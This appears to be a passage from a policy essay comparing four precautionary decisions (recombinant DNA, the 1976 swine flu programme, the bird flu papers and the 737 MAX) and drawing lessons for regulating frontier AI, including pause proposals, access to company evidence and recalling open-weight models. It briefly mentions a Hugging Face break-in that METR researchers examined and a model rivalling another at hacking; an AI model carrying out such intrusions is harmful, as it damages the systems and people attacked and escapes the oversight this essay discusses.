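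The House Transportation Committee accused Boeing and the FAA of having "gambled with the public's safety", Good Morning America reported. The committee's final report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, also examines who at the FAA knew about the agency's December 2018 risk analysis of the 737 MAX. An expert panel of the National Academies later reviewed the FAA's risk analysis method and made 13 recommendations. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

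### Comparing the four cases

| | Did the uncertainty reach the decision-maker? | Was the checker independent? | Could officials undo the response? | Was there a review date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, because the scientists raising the doubts also made the first decisions | Mostly not | Yes | Asilomar served as one, and NIH later revised its guidelines |
| Swine flu | Only as the word "unknown" | Mostly not, since CDC ran the advisory committee | They could stop vaccinating but not reverse an injection | No |
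| Bird flu papers | Yes, including the minority's reasons in March | Partly, since NIH funded the research and ran the board's office | They could end secrecy but not publication | The research pause had one, but the advice to withhold details did not |
| 737 MAX | There was an estimate, but it is unclear how senior the officials who saw it were | Partly, since the FAA relied on Boeing for much of its information | Yes, they could ground the fleet at any time | Boeing was due to deliver a fix, but there was no known date for reconsidering whether to keep flying |

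A number does not always convey uncertainty better than words. Ford would have learned more from "2 to 20 percent" than from "unknown", but the FAA's precise estimate hid a guess about pilots. The bird flu board did better in March by publishing the vote and both sets of reasons. Officials could see from its report that the main dispute was whether one virus had two properties, which further experiments might settle.

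An advisory body can also be less independent than it looks. Sencer chose the members of the swine flu committee and chaired the meeting at which no one answered Alexander's question. The bird flu board had outside members, but one of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. The board also had new data, so its change of mind does not prove him right.

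Officials can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse by splitting it into steps. Sencer's memo set one deadline for both making the swine flu vaccine and giving it to people. Making it committed the government to spending money, while giving it exposed people to an unknown side effect. The bird flu board first recommended withholding the details of the research, so it could still recommend publication three months later.

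Staats recommended that when health officials have to decide on very limited data, they schedule formal re-evaluations. Sencer replied that officials had in effect reviewed the swine flu programme three times. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials also need to write down beforehand what evidence would change their minds. In July 1976, for example, they could have compared four months without an outbreak against a standard set in March. Sencer and Millar add that a programme is harder to change or stop once it is a presidential initiative.

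### Hindsight and famous failures

Different outcomes would not have made the reasoning behind these decisions any better, but it is easy to judge decisions by how they turn out. In experiments the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same facts. If swine flu had spread in the autumn of 1976, Sencer might now be famous for saving thousands of lives. If Boeing had finished its software before a second crash, few people would have heard of the FAA's analysis.

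Four well-known cases cannot show how often officials get such decisions wrong. People remember swine flu because the programme failed and the 737 MAX because 346 people died, but most of the hundreds of safety directives the FAA issues each year attract little attention. Relying on one case could also mislead an official, who might wait too long after reading only about swine flu or act on every warning after reading only about the MAX.

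False alarms may be rarer than people think. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found that only four, including swine flu, had been false. Many of the others involved real risks or unsettled science. But their list could include only alarms that somebody had publicly called false, so it may leave out unnecessary precautions that nobody questioned.

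### Where AI differs

#### Speed

Three years passed between the first letter about recombinant DNA and the NIH guidelines, and scientists put off the most worrying experiments in the meantime. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter compared the pause to earlier limits on other technologies, including gain-of-function research, which covers Fouchier's work. By contrast with the DNA scientists, no leading AI developer paused in response.

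Biologists in 1974 had less to lose from waiting than AI companies do now. Most depended on the same few public funders, and a scientist who ignored the pause risked the funders' disapproval. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and rivals can catch up within months, as GLM-5.2 did with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. If rules for AI took three years to write, they would have to cover models that did not exist when the work began.

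#### Private control of the evidence

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg wrote that most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s were at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists by then worked for companies. The point applies even more strongly to frontier AI, where most of the evidence comes from inside companies.

Boeing also held much of the evidence about its aircraft, but the FAA had the legal power to demand documents and ground the fleet, and official investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia examined the crashes. METR's researchers had to ask OpenAI when they wanted more records of the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission can demand documents, so its position is closer to the FAA's.

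#### Copies that nobody can recall

Airlines know where their aircraft are, so regulators can ground a fleet within days. Regulators can have a hosted model taken offline even faster, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. The grounding of the 737 MAX is therefore a reasonable comparison for shutting down a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

An open-weight model is more like the bird flu papers, because nobody can take back what other people have already copied. The model may be harder to control in one respect, because anyone who downloads it needs only enough computing power to run it, whereas someone who reads Fouchier's paper still needs a virus, a laboratory and considerable skill to repeat the experiment. A government that wants to wait for more evidence has to do so before the developer publishes the weights.
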